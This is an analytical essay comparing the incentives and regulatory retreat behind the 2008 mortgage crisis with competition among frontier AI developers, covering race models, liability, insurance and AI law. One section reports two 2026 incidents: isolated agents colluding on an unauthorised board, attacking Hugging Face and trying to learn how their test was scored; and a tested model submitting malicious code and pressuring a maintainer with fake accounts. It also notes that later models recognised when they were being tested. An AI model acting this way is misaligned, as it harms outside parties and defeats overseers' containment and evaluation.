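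Suppose each of two banks has a 10 percent chance of failing. A bank that survives and buys its failed rival cheaply gains $100 million. If the state rescues a bank, its owners keep $200 million that they would otherwise have lost. The banks can choose unrelated kinds of lending or the same kind:

- If they choose unrelated kinds, each has a 9 percent chance of buying the other and a 1 percent chance that both fail and need a rescue. Together these chances are worth $11 million to each bank.
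- If they choose the same kind, they survive or fail together. The 10 percent chance of a rescue is worth $20 million to each.

Both banks therefore choose the same kind of investment, which makes it ten times as likely that they fail together. They would choose different kinds if buying the other bank cheaply after it failed were worth more to them than a rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer found that small banks have a stronger reason to copy others, because a larger bank can easily buy a small one that fails alone.

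If governments rescue firms that fail together, each firm's share of the loss falls as more of its rivals take the same risk. When one lender loosens its standards, the next lender would therefore bear a smaller share of the loss if it did the same. This adds to the matching condition, which has so far treated a firm's share as fixed.

There is little direct evidence that mortgage lenders counted on a government rescue. Prince maintained that he saw no material danger in the senior bonds, and if so, he had no reason to count on one. If Lehman's managers were counting on one, they were wrong. The expectation may have mattered more to creditors of the banks and Fannie Mae. If they thought the government would repay them, they had no need to charge higher interest to institutions that lent badly. That cheap funding would have encouraged bad lending even if nobody at those institutions planned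 to fail.

### Executives who kept their shares

If bank executives had already taken their money out, they could more easily ignore later losses. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) found that from 2000 to 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion through cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman Brothers took out about $1 billion. They also lost a great deal on the shares they still held, but the collapse did not wipe them out, contrary to the common story. Their pay could have given them a reason to take excessive risks.

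Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, compared many banks and found that those whose chief executives had interests closer to those of shareholders did no better in the crisis, with some evidence that they did worse. The chief executives had not sold their shares in advance, and they suffered very large losses.

These findings are compatible. An executive who has already taken out a fortune can bear to lose another, which is the first paper's point. But an executive who expected a crash would have sold the remaining shares too, and few did. Good incentives make people act on their estimate of a danger, but they don't help much if the estimate is wrong.

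Prince told the commission that Citigroup and its predecessors had long paid senior people partly in shares and required them to keep all of these while they worked there. After a merger in 1998 the company let them sell a quarter, but Prince said he kept all of his. The price fell about 98 percent, from $52 or $53 to $0.97, and he said he still owned "virtually every share". He thought people who ran individual trading desks might have had reasons to act aggressively, but that leaders with a share programme like his were "pretty well aligned" with shareholders.

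Prince was defending his record, and he did not lose everything he had earned, because some of it was in cash. Even so, a personal stake of this size should have made him want to know about bad mortgages, and it did not prevent the error. He had also made the chief risk officer's department independent of Citigroup's businesses, and he said its pay did not depend on their profits, revenues or volumes, but the department still missed the danger in the senior bonds.

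Even an executive who serves shareholders faithfully may take more risk than the public would want, because shareholders' losses are limited to what they invested. The shareholders of the savings bank described above would together lose at most the $5 billion they had put in, however large the insurance fund's loss.

The same limit applies to AI companies whose founders and staff own a lot of stock. Their holdings give them a strong reason to avoid anything that would ruin the company, but no financial reason to care whether an accident only just ruins it or does a hundred times as much damage.

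### AI harms that appear early and late

Many failures of AI systems show up quickly. A customer may notice faulty software the same day a model writes it. Other harms would take much longer to appear. A thief who copies a model's weights in March might not use them until December, and someone who gets help making a pathogen still needs months in a laboratory. A developer that uses a model with a hidden flaw to help train its successors might not discover the flaw until several models later.

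AI developers know less than lenders did about when to expect such losses. The contract for a 2/28 mortgage stated the month in which the payment would jump, so a careful analyst could work out when trouble was likely. There is no comparable schedule for the misuse of a stolen model. A release that has caused no harm after a year may be safe, or it may cause harm later.

Two incidents in July 2026 gave AI developers some early evidence. One was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot". METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored.

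The UK AI Security Institute had a smaller incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, although when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

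The break-in is the better evidence about a developer's safeguards, because OpenAI had meant to contain the agents and failed, and an outside company suffered the consequences. The institute had deliberately given its model internet access and switched off its protections against hacking, so that incident is evidence of what the model is inclined to do when nothing stops it, but not of how often customers would see such behaviour. Later Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

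Mortgage lenders had some early losses. During and after the 2001 recession, serious arrears on subprime loans rose above 10 percent, while prime loans were largely unaffected. That was a clear sign of how subprime borrowers would fare in a downturn, but lenders could attribute all these early losses to a passing recession. House prices kept rising, the arrears fell again, and lenders went on to make far more subprime loans.

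The 2026 incidents are better warnings in this respect, because they show how a failure happened as well as the damage it did. Investigators could read what the agents had written to each other, and the institute could run its scenario again, whereas an investor in 2003 could not rerun the recession to see what would have happened if house prices had fallen. But the incidents are warnings about only one kind of harm. An agent that breaks into a company leaves traces within days, so a decline in such break-ins would show that developers were getting better at preventing them, but it would be very little evidence about whether anyone was using a model to design a weapon.

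The security incidents may have had some effect on developers. OpenAI was pausing some frontier training in August, and in September the heads of several companies said that AI development needed to slow down. The incidents are less likely to have caused Anthropic's delay in November, since Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. In the mortgage market, by contrast, lending standards fell furthest just after the early arrears of 2001 to 2003.

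### Racing at a negative expected value

Prince said he had not seen the danger. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic can't say that, because in 2023 they signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies have kept building more powerful models. These leaders may not believe the statement. Another possible explanation is that a company can fear a catastrophe and expect to lose from the race on average, but still do better by taking part than by staying out.

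*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out this second explanation in a formal model. Firms in the model compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a catastrophe.

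An invented example shows why a firm might race. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if all goes well, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 30 percent. On average, the firm that builds it would get 70 percent of 100 minus 30 percent of 300, a loss of 20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it.

If four rivals are going to build it anyway, a fifth firm that stays out still has a 30 percent chance of losing 300, an expected loss of 90. If it joins and has a one in five chance of winning, it gains 14 on average, which reduces its expected loss to 76. The firm is therefore better off joining, although it would be better off still if nobody raced. Dziuda says in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms will suffer from a catastrophe "whether they're in the market or not", so they may as well take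 part and hope to win.

Whether this happens depends on the number of firms. In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

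Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the same cutoff. The risk can fall when there are few firms, because they may use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, but it rises when there are many. Restricting every developer's computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few developers, contrary to what most people who propose such limits expect.

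In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) reaches a starker conclusion from a model of two players who decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms both. Each player bears the loss from a catastrophe whether it moves first or second, so the loss cancels out of the decision. In the example above, if the loss from a catastrophe rises from 300 to 3,000, the fifth firm expects to lose 900 by staying out and 886 by joining, so it still gains 14 by joining. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

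But the loss from a catastrophe drops out of the firm's decision only if that decision doesn't change the risk. If the loss is 300, the fifth firm should stay out when joining would raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 percent to more than about 34 percent. If the loss is 3,000, an increase of half a percentage point is enough to keep it out. A firm that thinks its own caution makes even a small difference should therefore become more careful as the stakes rise. Tan's result applies best to a company that believes its rivals almost entirely determine the outcome. The leading AI developers have less reason than most to believe this, because there are only a few of them.

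Tan also argues that "warning shots", disasters well short of extinction, will not slow the race because they don't reduce the winner's prize. The pause at OpenAI and the calls for a slowdown are some evidence against this, though a delay of weeks sacrifices much less than letting a rival win. Tan contrasts the result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players can sustain restraint if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model, the players choose before the race begins. Restraint is harder in Tan's model because each player assumes the other is already racing.

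A careful mortgage lender could escape much of the damage. Wells Fargo was healthy enough in 2008 to buy Wachovia, and Hudson City had record profits. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, rewards like these might keep a bank from copying its rivals. A careful AI company would get no such reward from a catastrophe that destroyed it along with its competitors. It could still benefit from smaller AI accidents, since its better safety record might win customers from a company that had just let its agents attack a stranger's servers.

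The Chicago model gives some support to unilateral promises. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. This conflicts with Anthropic's argument in February 2026 that if it paused, the least careful companies would set the pace. But the model's prediction depends on the commitment being convincing, and rivals had good reason to doubt a promise that Anthropic could revise whenever it liked. They also could not check whether Anthropic was keeping it.

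### When more competitors make the race safer

A year earlier, Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) had reached the opposite result about the number of firms. In its model, each firm chooses how tightly to restrict its technology rather than how to divide its resources, and the loosest choice determines the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the firms compete for a prize, and a firm with looser restrictions is more likely to win.

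In every stable outcome in which firms don't randomise, they all choose the same level of strictness. A firm that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens until it matches the loosest. The firm that cares most about winning relative to the danger determines how strict the others can be, and total recklessness is always one possible outcome.

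Adding firms to a race between two can make it safer. Loosening a little is less likely to win the race against nine rivals than against one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for the firm. Suppose each firm cares ten times as much about avoiding a catastrophe as about winning, the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen, and a firm 10 percent looser than a single rival would win 57 percent of the time. The safest stable outcome then has a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe with two firms, and Polborn's formula gives 2.6 percent with ten. But the formula checks only that no firm would gain from a small change, and one firm among the ten would gain by loosening a lot. Requiring that no firm would gain from a large change either raises the chance to about 3.4 percent, which is still lower than with two firms.

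The strength of the competition matters more than the number of firms. If a firm 10 percent looser than a single rival won the contest 95 percent of the time, the chance of catastrophe with two firms would be about 42 percent. The firms' preferences are the same in both cases, and only the value of a small lead differs.

The 2026 model fits better when an AI developer is dividing computing power and researchers between safety work and new capabilities, and in that model more rivals make the race more dangerous. The 2025 model fits better when the developer is deciding how much freedom to give a finished agent. In both models, two firms create more danger than one, so neither supports the idea that competition is harmless.

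In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) describe another way rivals can slow each other down. A firm may delay a release to learn from what happens to a competitor's. If the advantage of moving first is large, the firms instead deploy too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are.

Waiting helps only if the competitor's experience is informative. A lender that held back in 2003 to see how loans without down payments performed would have seen very few defaults by 2005, and would probably have concluded that it had been too cautious. If a rival's agents start deleting customers' files, an AI developer can learn from that quickly. But if a harm takes years to appear, the developer would wrongly conclude in the meantime that its caution had been unnecessary.

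### Lawsuits and insurance

If a court can make a developer pay for the damage it does, the cost no longer falls equally on every firm. Tan finds that liability can eliminate the suicide region in a two-player race if it reaches twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that liability would still deter firms beforehand, because the same failure could cause a smaller accident that leaves the courts working, and a firm can't tell in advance which will happen.

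California's lawsuit against OpenAI will test how far such liability reaches. The state's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The outcome may depend on facts particular to the incident. But the state sued only four months after the break-in, whereas the SEC's case against Countrywide's executives came years after the company had made its worst loans.

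The kind of harm was a major reason for the speed. The agents left records, they belonged to one company, and OpenAI had let METR investigate. It would be much harder to prove which company's model had helped someone plan an attack, particularly if the attacker had used several. Delay makes proof harder still, because witnesses leave and companies replace their models. So the law is likely to raise a developer's share of the cost most for harms that appear quickly and are easy to trace.

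Liability is also weaker if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, as Thomas pointed out. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a risk that adds a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion in damage. The expected cost to the public is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected cost is $5 billion. It will take the risk for a gain of $6 billion.

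*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses this problem and several others that weaken a developer's incentives. Trout works at an AI insurance company. Customers have less reason to punish a company for accidents that hurt strangers than for accidents that hurt them. A company may also expect the government to bail it out. And an accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the company responsible would bear only part of that loss. This last problem is a mild version of the Chicago model, in which one firm's failure hurts its rivals however careful they have been.

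Insurance moves the loss again, this time to the insurer, so a developer with full cover has less reason to be careful unless the insurer watches it closely, raises the premium for bad practice or refuses to pay for gross negligence. Insurers did not do this well for mortgages. AIG sold protection on mortgage bonds and needed a rescue when too many of its customers had claims at once.

Insurance policies typically exclude the catastrophic risks that matter most for AI, and Trout does not expect a market for covering them to form by itself. A car insurer can collect premiums from a million drivers and be fairly sure that they won't all crash on the same day. But there are only a few frontier developers, and they use similar methods, so one discovery about how to defeat a model's safeguards could lead to claims from all of them. Much like a holder of senior mortgage bonds, their insurer would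 collect small payments in most years and face ruin in a bad one.

The reasoning about failing together could apply to AI even without a financial rescue. If one developer broke its safety promises, a government could punish it to deter the others. If all of them did, and hospitals, banks and the army depended on their models, the government might be unwilling to shut them down. Each company would then be safer from punishment because the others had broken their promises too. This is speculation, as no government has yet faced the choice, but it follows the same steps as Acharya and Yorulmazer's argument.

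### Risks without a loss history

Lenders had records of millions of mortgages, but these were misleading because most came from years of rising house prices. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. If a lender makes 10,000 loans and 5 percent of the borrowers default, it can be fairly confident that the default rate under those conditions is between 4.5 and 5.5 percent. Five years without an AI catastrophe would be about 90 percent likely if the yearly chance were 2 percent and about 99 percent likely if it were 0.2 percent, so five such years would hardly help anyone tell which figure is right.

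Estimates of the danger therefore rest mostly on judgement. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, bases the size of the risk on expert opinion. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If the risk is 0.1 percent, the value falls to $10,000, and experts cannot use the frequency of past disasters to determine which estimate is right.

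Physicists on the Manhattan Project had a similar problem when they asked whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. An early hydrogen bomb test released two and a half times the predicted energy because its designers had used a wrong model, which assumed that one form of lithium would play little part in the reaction.

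Lehman's analysts had a reasonable model of what would happen to subprime loans if house prices fell, but they gave a fall too low a probability. When prices did fall, lenders and regulators could at least see what had gone wrong. The houses were still there, the government could replace the money that banks had lost, and lenders began asking for proof of income again.

An AI company might get the same kind of help if its debts threatened the financial system. But no government can recall a dangerous model once many people have copies of its weights, or bring back the people killed in an epidemic the model helped cause. A developer therefore can't count on a rescue from the worst outcomes, which ought to make it more careful than a bank. Mortgage lenders eventually corrected their estimates of risk after taking losses, but an AI developer can't wait for the first of these outcomes to correct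 its own.

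## Regulatory retreat in mortgage lending and in AI

Before 2008, American regulators had the legal authority to uphold mortgage lending standards without waiting for losses, but they mostly did not use it. This retreat took three forms. The Federal Reserve left a power unused. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, blocked state rules. And because banks could choose their supervisor, the agencies had a reason to compete for them by being lenient.

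### The Federal Reserve's unused power

Congress passed the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act in 1994 after hearing about homeowners, some of them elderly, who had paid for repairs such as a new roof with loans they could not afford. For the most expensive refinancing and home-improvement loans, the act required lenders to consider whether the borrower could repay. It also directed the Federal Reserve to prohibit practices it found unfair or deceptive, for all mortgages and all lenders.

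The act's own protections applied only to loans with interest rates at least 10 percentage points above the rate on comparable Treasury securities, or with very high fees. Few subprime loans cost that much. In December 2001 the Federal Reserve lowered the margin to 8 points, the lowest the law allowed, and began counting credit insurance that borrowers paid for up front as a fee. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010), the Federal Reserve's economists had data suggesting that these changes would raise the share of subprime first mortgages covered from 9 percent to as much as 38 percent. The actual figure was about 1 percent, probably in part because lenders changed their terms. If Treasury securities paid 5 percent, for example, a lender that had planned to charge 13.5 percent could charge 12.9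 percent and avoid the act's protections.

The insurance change worked much better. Lenders largely stopped selling the product, according to Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024).

A rule about how lenders approved loans would have been harder to avoid than one that depended on price. Federal Reserve staff proposed such a rule after hearings in 2000. It would have barred lenders from making any mortgage based on the value of the house without regard to the borrower's ability to repay. *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, says senior officials rejected the proposal because they feared that a broad rule would stop legitimate loans and that lenders would easily get around a detailed one. The second fear was reasonable, given what lenders did after 2001.

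Concern about competition was also one reason the Federal Reserve did not act. Its staff wanted to examine mortgage companies affiliated with banks. Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, and other officials worried that this would put those companies at a disadvantage against independent lenders, which the Federal Reserve could not examine. But a rule under the 1994 act would have bound independent lenders too, so the Federal Reserve could have set the kind of common standard for mortgages that Chuck Prince later wanted for buyout loans.

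Enforcing it would have been hard because no federal agency routinely examined independent mortgage companies. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor who wanted closer supervision, compared the mortgage business to "a city with a murder law, but no cops on the beat". Still, honest lenders follow many rules without being examined, and investors would have been warier of loans that broke federal law.

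In July 2008, a year after the subprime market had shut down, the Federal Reserve finally required lenders to verify income and ability to repay on nearly all subprime loans. Ben Bernanke, who became chairman in 2006 and had shared many of the earlier doubts, later concluded that the 1994 act was "probably the best method then available" against unsafe lending.

### The Comptroller blocks state laws

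States acted before the Federal Reserve did. North Carolina passed the first comprehensive law against predatory lending in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had one. These laws restricted practices such as steering borrowers into needlessly expensive loans, lending without considering whether they could repay, and charging large penalties for repaying early.

On 7 January 2004 the OCC exempted national banks and their mortgage subsidiaries from most state laws on the terms of credit, a federal override known as preemption. The agency that supervised savings banks had claimed the same exemption for them since 1996. The OCC argued that differing state laws were expensive for banks that lent in several states. It still barred national banks from making loans that relied mainly on what they could recover by foreclosing.

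The state laws still applied to independent mortgage companies, state-chartered banks and brokers. Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Moves Forward With Mortgage Preemption Rule* reported that the change could put state-chartered lenders at a competitive disadvantage, especially those that made subprime loans. New Century told investors in its 2004 annual filing that it might lose market share to national banks for this reason. This risk turned out to matter, although companies also list many remote ones in such filings.

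Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, used the preemption to measure what happens when lenders become free to make riskier loans. The preemption should have had the greatest effect in states with strict laws and, within those states, in counties where national banks already made many of the loans. They therefore combined three comparisons: before and after 2004, between counties with many and few national-bank loans, and between states with and without the laws.

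Suppose that, in states with the laws, lending grows by 30 percent in counties with many national-bank loans and by 12 percent in counties with few. The 18-point gap might be due to something else about national banks, such as cheaper funding. If the gap is 6 points in states without the laws, where the preemption changed nothing, subtracting it from 18 leaves 12 points, which is a better estimate of the preemption's effect.

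Annual lending rose by an estimated 11 to 15 percent more in counties where national banks lent the most than in counties where they lent the least. Lending in the two groups had followed similar paths before 2004, and there was no such effect in states without the laws. National banks in the affected states also made more high-cost loans and more loans to people who already had large debts relative to income.

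In the most affected counties, the preemption lowered the share of borrowers who fell behind on mortgage payments by about 30 percent during the boom, then raised it by a similar amount during the recession. Easier credit helped struggling families refinance but left them with more debt when house prices fell. A regulator who checked the results in 2006 would have concluded that the preemption had made lending safer.

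### Lenders the preemption did not cover

The preemption also allowed the most direct test in the mortgage record of whether competition erodes lending standards, because it freed one group of lenders from the law while their rivals remained bound by it. If those rivals also loosened their standards, mainly where they competed with the freed lenders, competition is a likely reason.

Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015), in *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, ran this test on almost 7 million securitized loans from 2002 to 2005, about half of them in states with predatory-lending laws. After the preemption, the share of national banks' loans with an early-repayment penalty rose by about 14 percentage points relative to other lenders in the same states. The average share across the sample was about 30 percent. The credit scores of the national banks' borrowers fell by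 about 40 points relative to those of other lenders' borrowers.

The other lenders could not copy the penalties, which state law still restricted, but they could loosen terms that the state laws left alone. In counties where national banks had a substantial share of the market, these lenders made more of three kinds of loan:

| Type of loan | Increase among lenders still under state law |
|---|---|
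| Interest-only | 5 percentage points |
| Adjustable-rate | 6 percentage points |
| Deferred repayment of principal | 6 percentage points |

The first figure is large given that only 17 percent of loans in the sample were interest-only. These changes were mostly absent where national banks had a small share of the market. The riskier loans were also about 5 percentage points more likely to default in the counties with more national banks.

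These results come close to showing that the uncovered lenders were matching their rivals. Lenders in states without the laws indicate roughly what the uncovered lenders would have done without the preemption, because it gave rivals in those states no new freedom. The two groups had been changing their loans in similar ways before 2004, but their loans began to differ soon afterwards.

The test has weaknesses. National banks were not spread randomly across counties, and the counties where they were strong may have differed in other ways that mattered after 2004. Di Maggio and colleagues tried to rule this out by pairing each such county with a similar one in a state without the laws, and the result held. National banks might also have lent to different kinds of borrowers than their rivals did. The study adjusted for credit scores and loan size relative to home value, which addresses much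 of this problem but not differences missing from the data.

The published version, *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), confirms the main finding and adds that the uncovered lenders attracted borrowers to these loans with low introductory rates. The loans had higher profit margins. So the lenders loosened their standards because of their rivals, but they may not have regretted it, and some might have opposed a rule that stopped every lender from doing so.

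By the study's estimate, the preemption's direct effect on national banks explains only about 10 percent of the rise in predatory loan terms. Even if the response of other lenders explained another 10 percent, most of the rise had other causes, as the rest of the mortgage record also suggests.

### Countrywide chooses another supervisor

An American bank can choose its federal supervisor by choosing its charter, the licence under which it operates. A national bank answers to the OCC. A state-chartered bank answers to its state and to either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Before 2011 a savings bank, or thrift, answered to the Office of Thrift Supervision. Having several supervisors can help, since one may notice what another missed, but it also lets a bank leave a strict supervisor.

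In March 2007, Countrywide exchanged its national bank charter for a thrift charter, which moved its supervision from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to the thrift agency. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, Federal Reserve staff had noted that Countrywide's managers considered the thrift agency's supervision less intrusive. The agency had a financial interest in attracting large lenders because its funding came from fees paid by the firms it supervised. Senate investigators found that Washington Mutual alone provided between 12 and 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

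Countrywide's change of supervisor came too late to explain its looser lending standards, because it had already made most of its worst loans under the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Charter shopping could have had an earlier effect if supervisors held back for fear of losing a bank, but there is little direct evidence of that. JP Morgan and HSBC moved to the OCC in 2004, the year of the preemption, but most of the banks that changed supervisors were small, and many did so because of a merger.

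Changing regulators would not have freed Countrywide from the federal guidance on interest-only loans and option ARMs, because the federal bank regulators, including the thrift agency, issued it jointly in September 2006. The guidance described how lenders should manage the risks of these loans, including the risk that borrowers could not afford the later payments. Such guidance sets out what examiners will look for but is not binding, so its effect depends on the examiners. A second statement, in June 2007, applied similar principles to subprime loans with low starting rates. Both came after the worst of the lending boom, and the federal agencies could not apply either to independent mortgage companies they did not supervise.

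Examiners can apply the same text quite differently. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied state-chartered banks, which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting. The law fixes the rotation, so a bank cannot arrange to see the more lenient examiner when it is in trouble. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. The study covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

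The final version of the study, published in 2014, linked the difference to the greater weight that state examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. It found no support for the idea that they hoped for jobs at the banks. The study is therefore good evidence that banks benefit from being able to choose their supervisor, but not that supervisors lowered their standards to attract banks. It also complicates the picture of strict states and a lax federal government, because state examiners were easier on the banks they inspected even though state legislatures wrote the tougher lending laws.

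The five big Wall Street investment banks were the largest firms to choose their supervisor. In 2004 the European Union required foreign financial groups operating there to have a single supervisor for the whole group. The SEC set up a voluntary programme, and all five banks chose it over the Federal Reserve and the thrift agency. The programme ended in 2008, by which time each of the five had failed, merged or come under the Federal Reserve.

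### The state of AI law in December 2026

The US federal government's clearest retreat on AI safety came on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. It had not required any particular safeguard or stopped any release, so the government mainly lost information about developers' practices rather than a standard they had to meet.

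In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American ones. CAISI still tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, through voluntary agreements with developers. Because the agreements are voluntary, CAISI can warn the public or the government about a model but can't stop its release.

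The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies direct AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. It also called for a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. But the plan kept some federal work on safety by asking CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

Other authorities have added binding rules over the same period:

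| Measure | Main duties for frontier developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report training runs and safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
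| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Test models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers a year later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Controls on AI in areas such as hiring | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December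 on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law, and the ban was removed. She said she wanted a common standard for the two states, an aim similar to the OCC's when it complained of a patchwork of rules in lending.

Europe's delay is a limited retreat on frontier safety. The postponed rules cover uses of AI in areas such as employment and education, and the European Commission said the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties on the most powerful general-purpose models kept their original dates. A developer with $50 billion in yearly sales that breached these duties could be fined up to 3 percent of sales, or $1.5 billion, while the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation.

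### Attempts to block state AI laws

The federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to look for ways to discourage them.

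In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law.

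As the draft illustrates, preemption doesn't always lower a standard. California lets developers check their own compliance, but regular outside audits could reveal whether they had followed their frameworks. A federal law with demanding audits might be stronger than the state laws it replaced. If it left developers with neither state rules nor audits, it would be much closer to what the OCC did in 2004.

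Preemption is also harder to achieve in AI. The OCC could exempt national banks on its own because Congress had created their charters and put the agency in charge of those banks. AI developers have no federal charter. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is a party to the dispute. A court could still strike down a particular state law, but a general ban on state AI laws would almost certainly need an act of Congress.

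Even in banking, the OCC's use of preemption remains contested. In May 2026 it finalized two rules to override state laws that require lenders to pay interest on money held for a borrower's taxes and insurance. Ten state attorneys general are challenging them, according to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Ten State Attorneys General Seek to Invalidate OCC Mortgage Escrow Rule* (2026).

### How far the parallel goes

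National banks had answered to federal examiners since the 1860s, and the largest had examiners on site all year. Supervisors therefore had many standards they could loosen, from capital requirements to the ratings they gave a bank's management. AI developers had almost no binding safety rules before 2023. In December 2026 they had more legal duties than when Executive Order 14110 was in force, even though the federal government had revoked it.

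AI developers are more like New Century than Citigroup in this respect, because a few state laws were the main limit on New Century's riskiest loans. But Citigroup had several supervisors and still bought mortgages that broke its own rules, so inspectors inside AI companies might not notice or stop a fall in standards.

The FTC has a broad power against unfair or deceptive business practices, comparable to the power over unfair lending that the Federal Reserve failed to use. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC was using this old power against AI companies even though the Action Plan had called for a review of its earlier investigations. The subpoenas only seek evidence and may not lead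 to any penalty or new safeguard.

Relying on a regulator's power to punish deception also has a drawback, because it can discourage companies from making safety commitments. A regulator may be able to punish a company for misleading people if it promises to pause and doesn't, but there is no broken promise to punish if the company never made one. California's SB 53 creates a similar incentive by holding a developer to whatever its framework contains, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less. The law limits this a little by requiring the developer to explain each material change in public.

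Lenders that remained under state laws after 2004 obeyed the restriction on prepayment penalties but loosened the terms that the laws did not restrict. Similarly, an AI developer subject to SB 53 that competes with one outside it might publish all the required documents but shorten the safety tests behind them. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by regulating the practices that matter most, if they can identify them.

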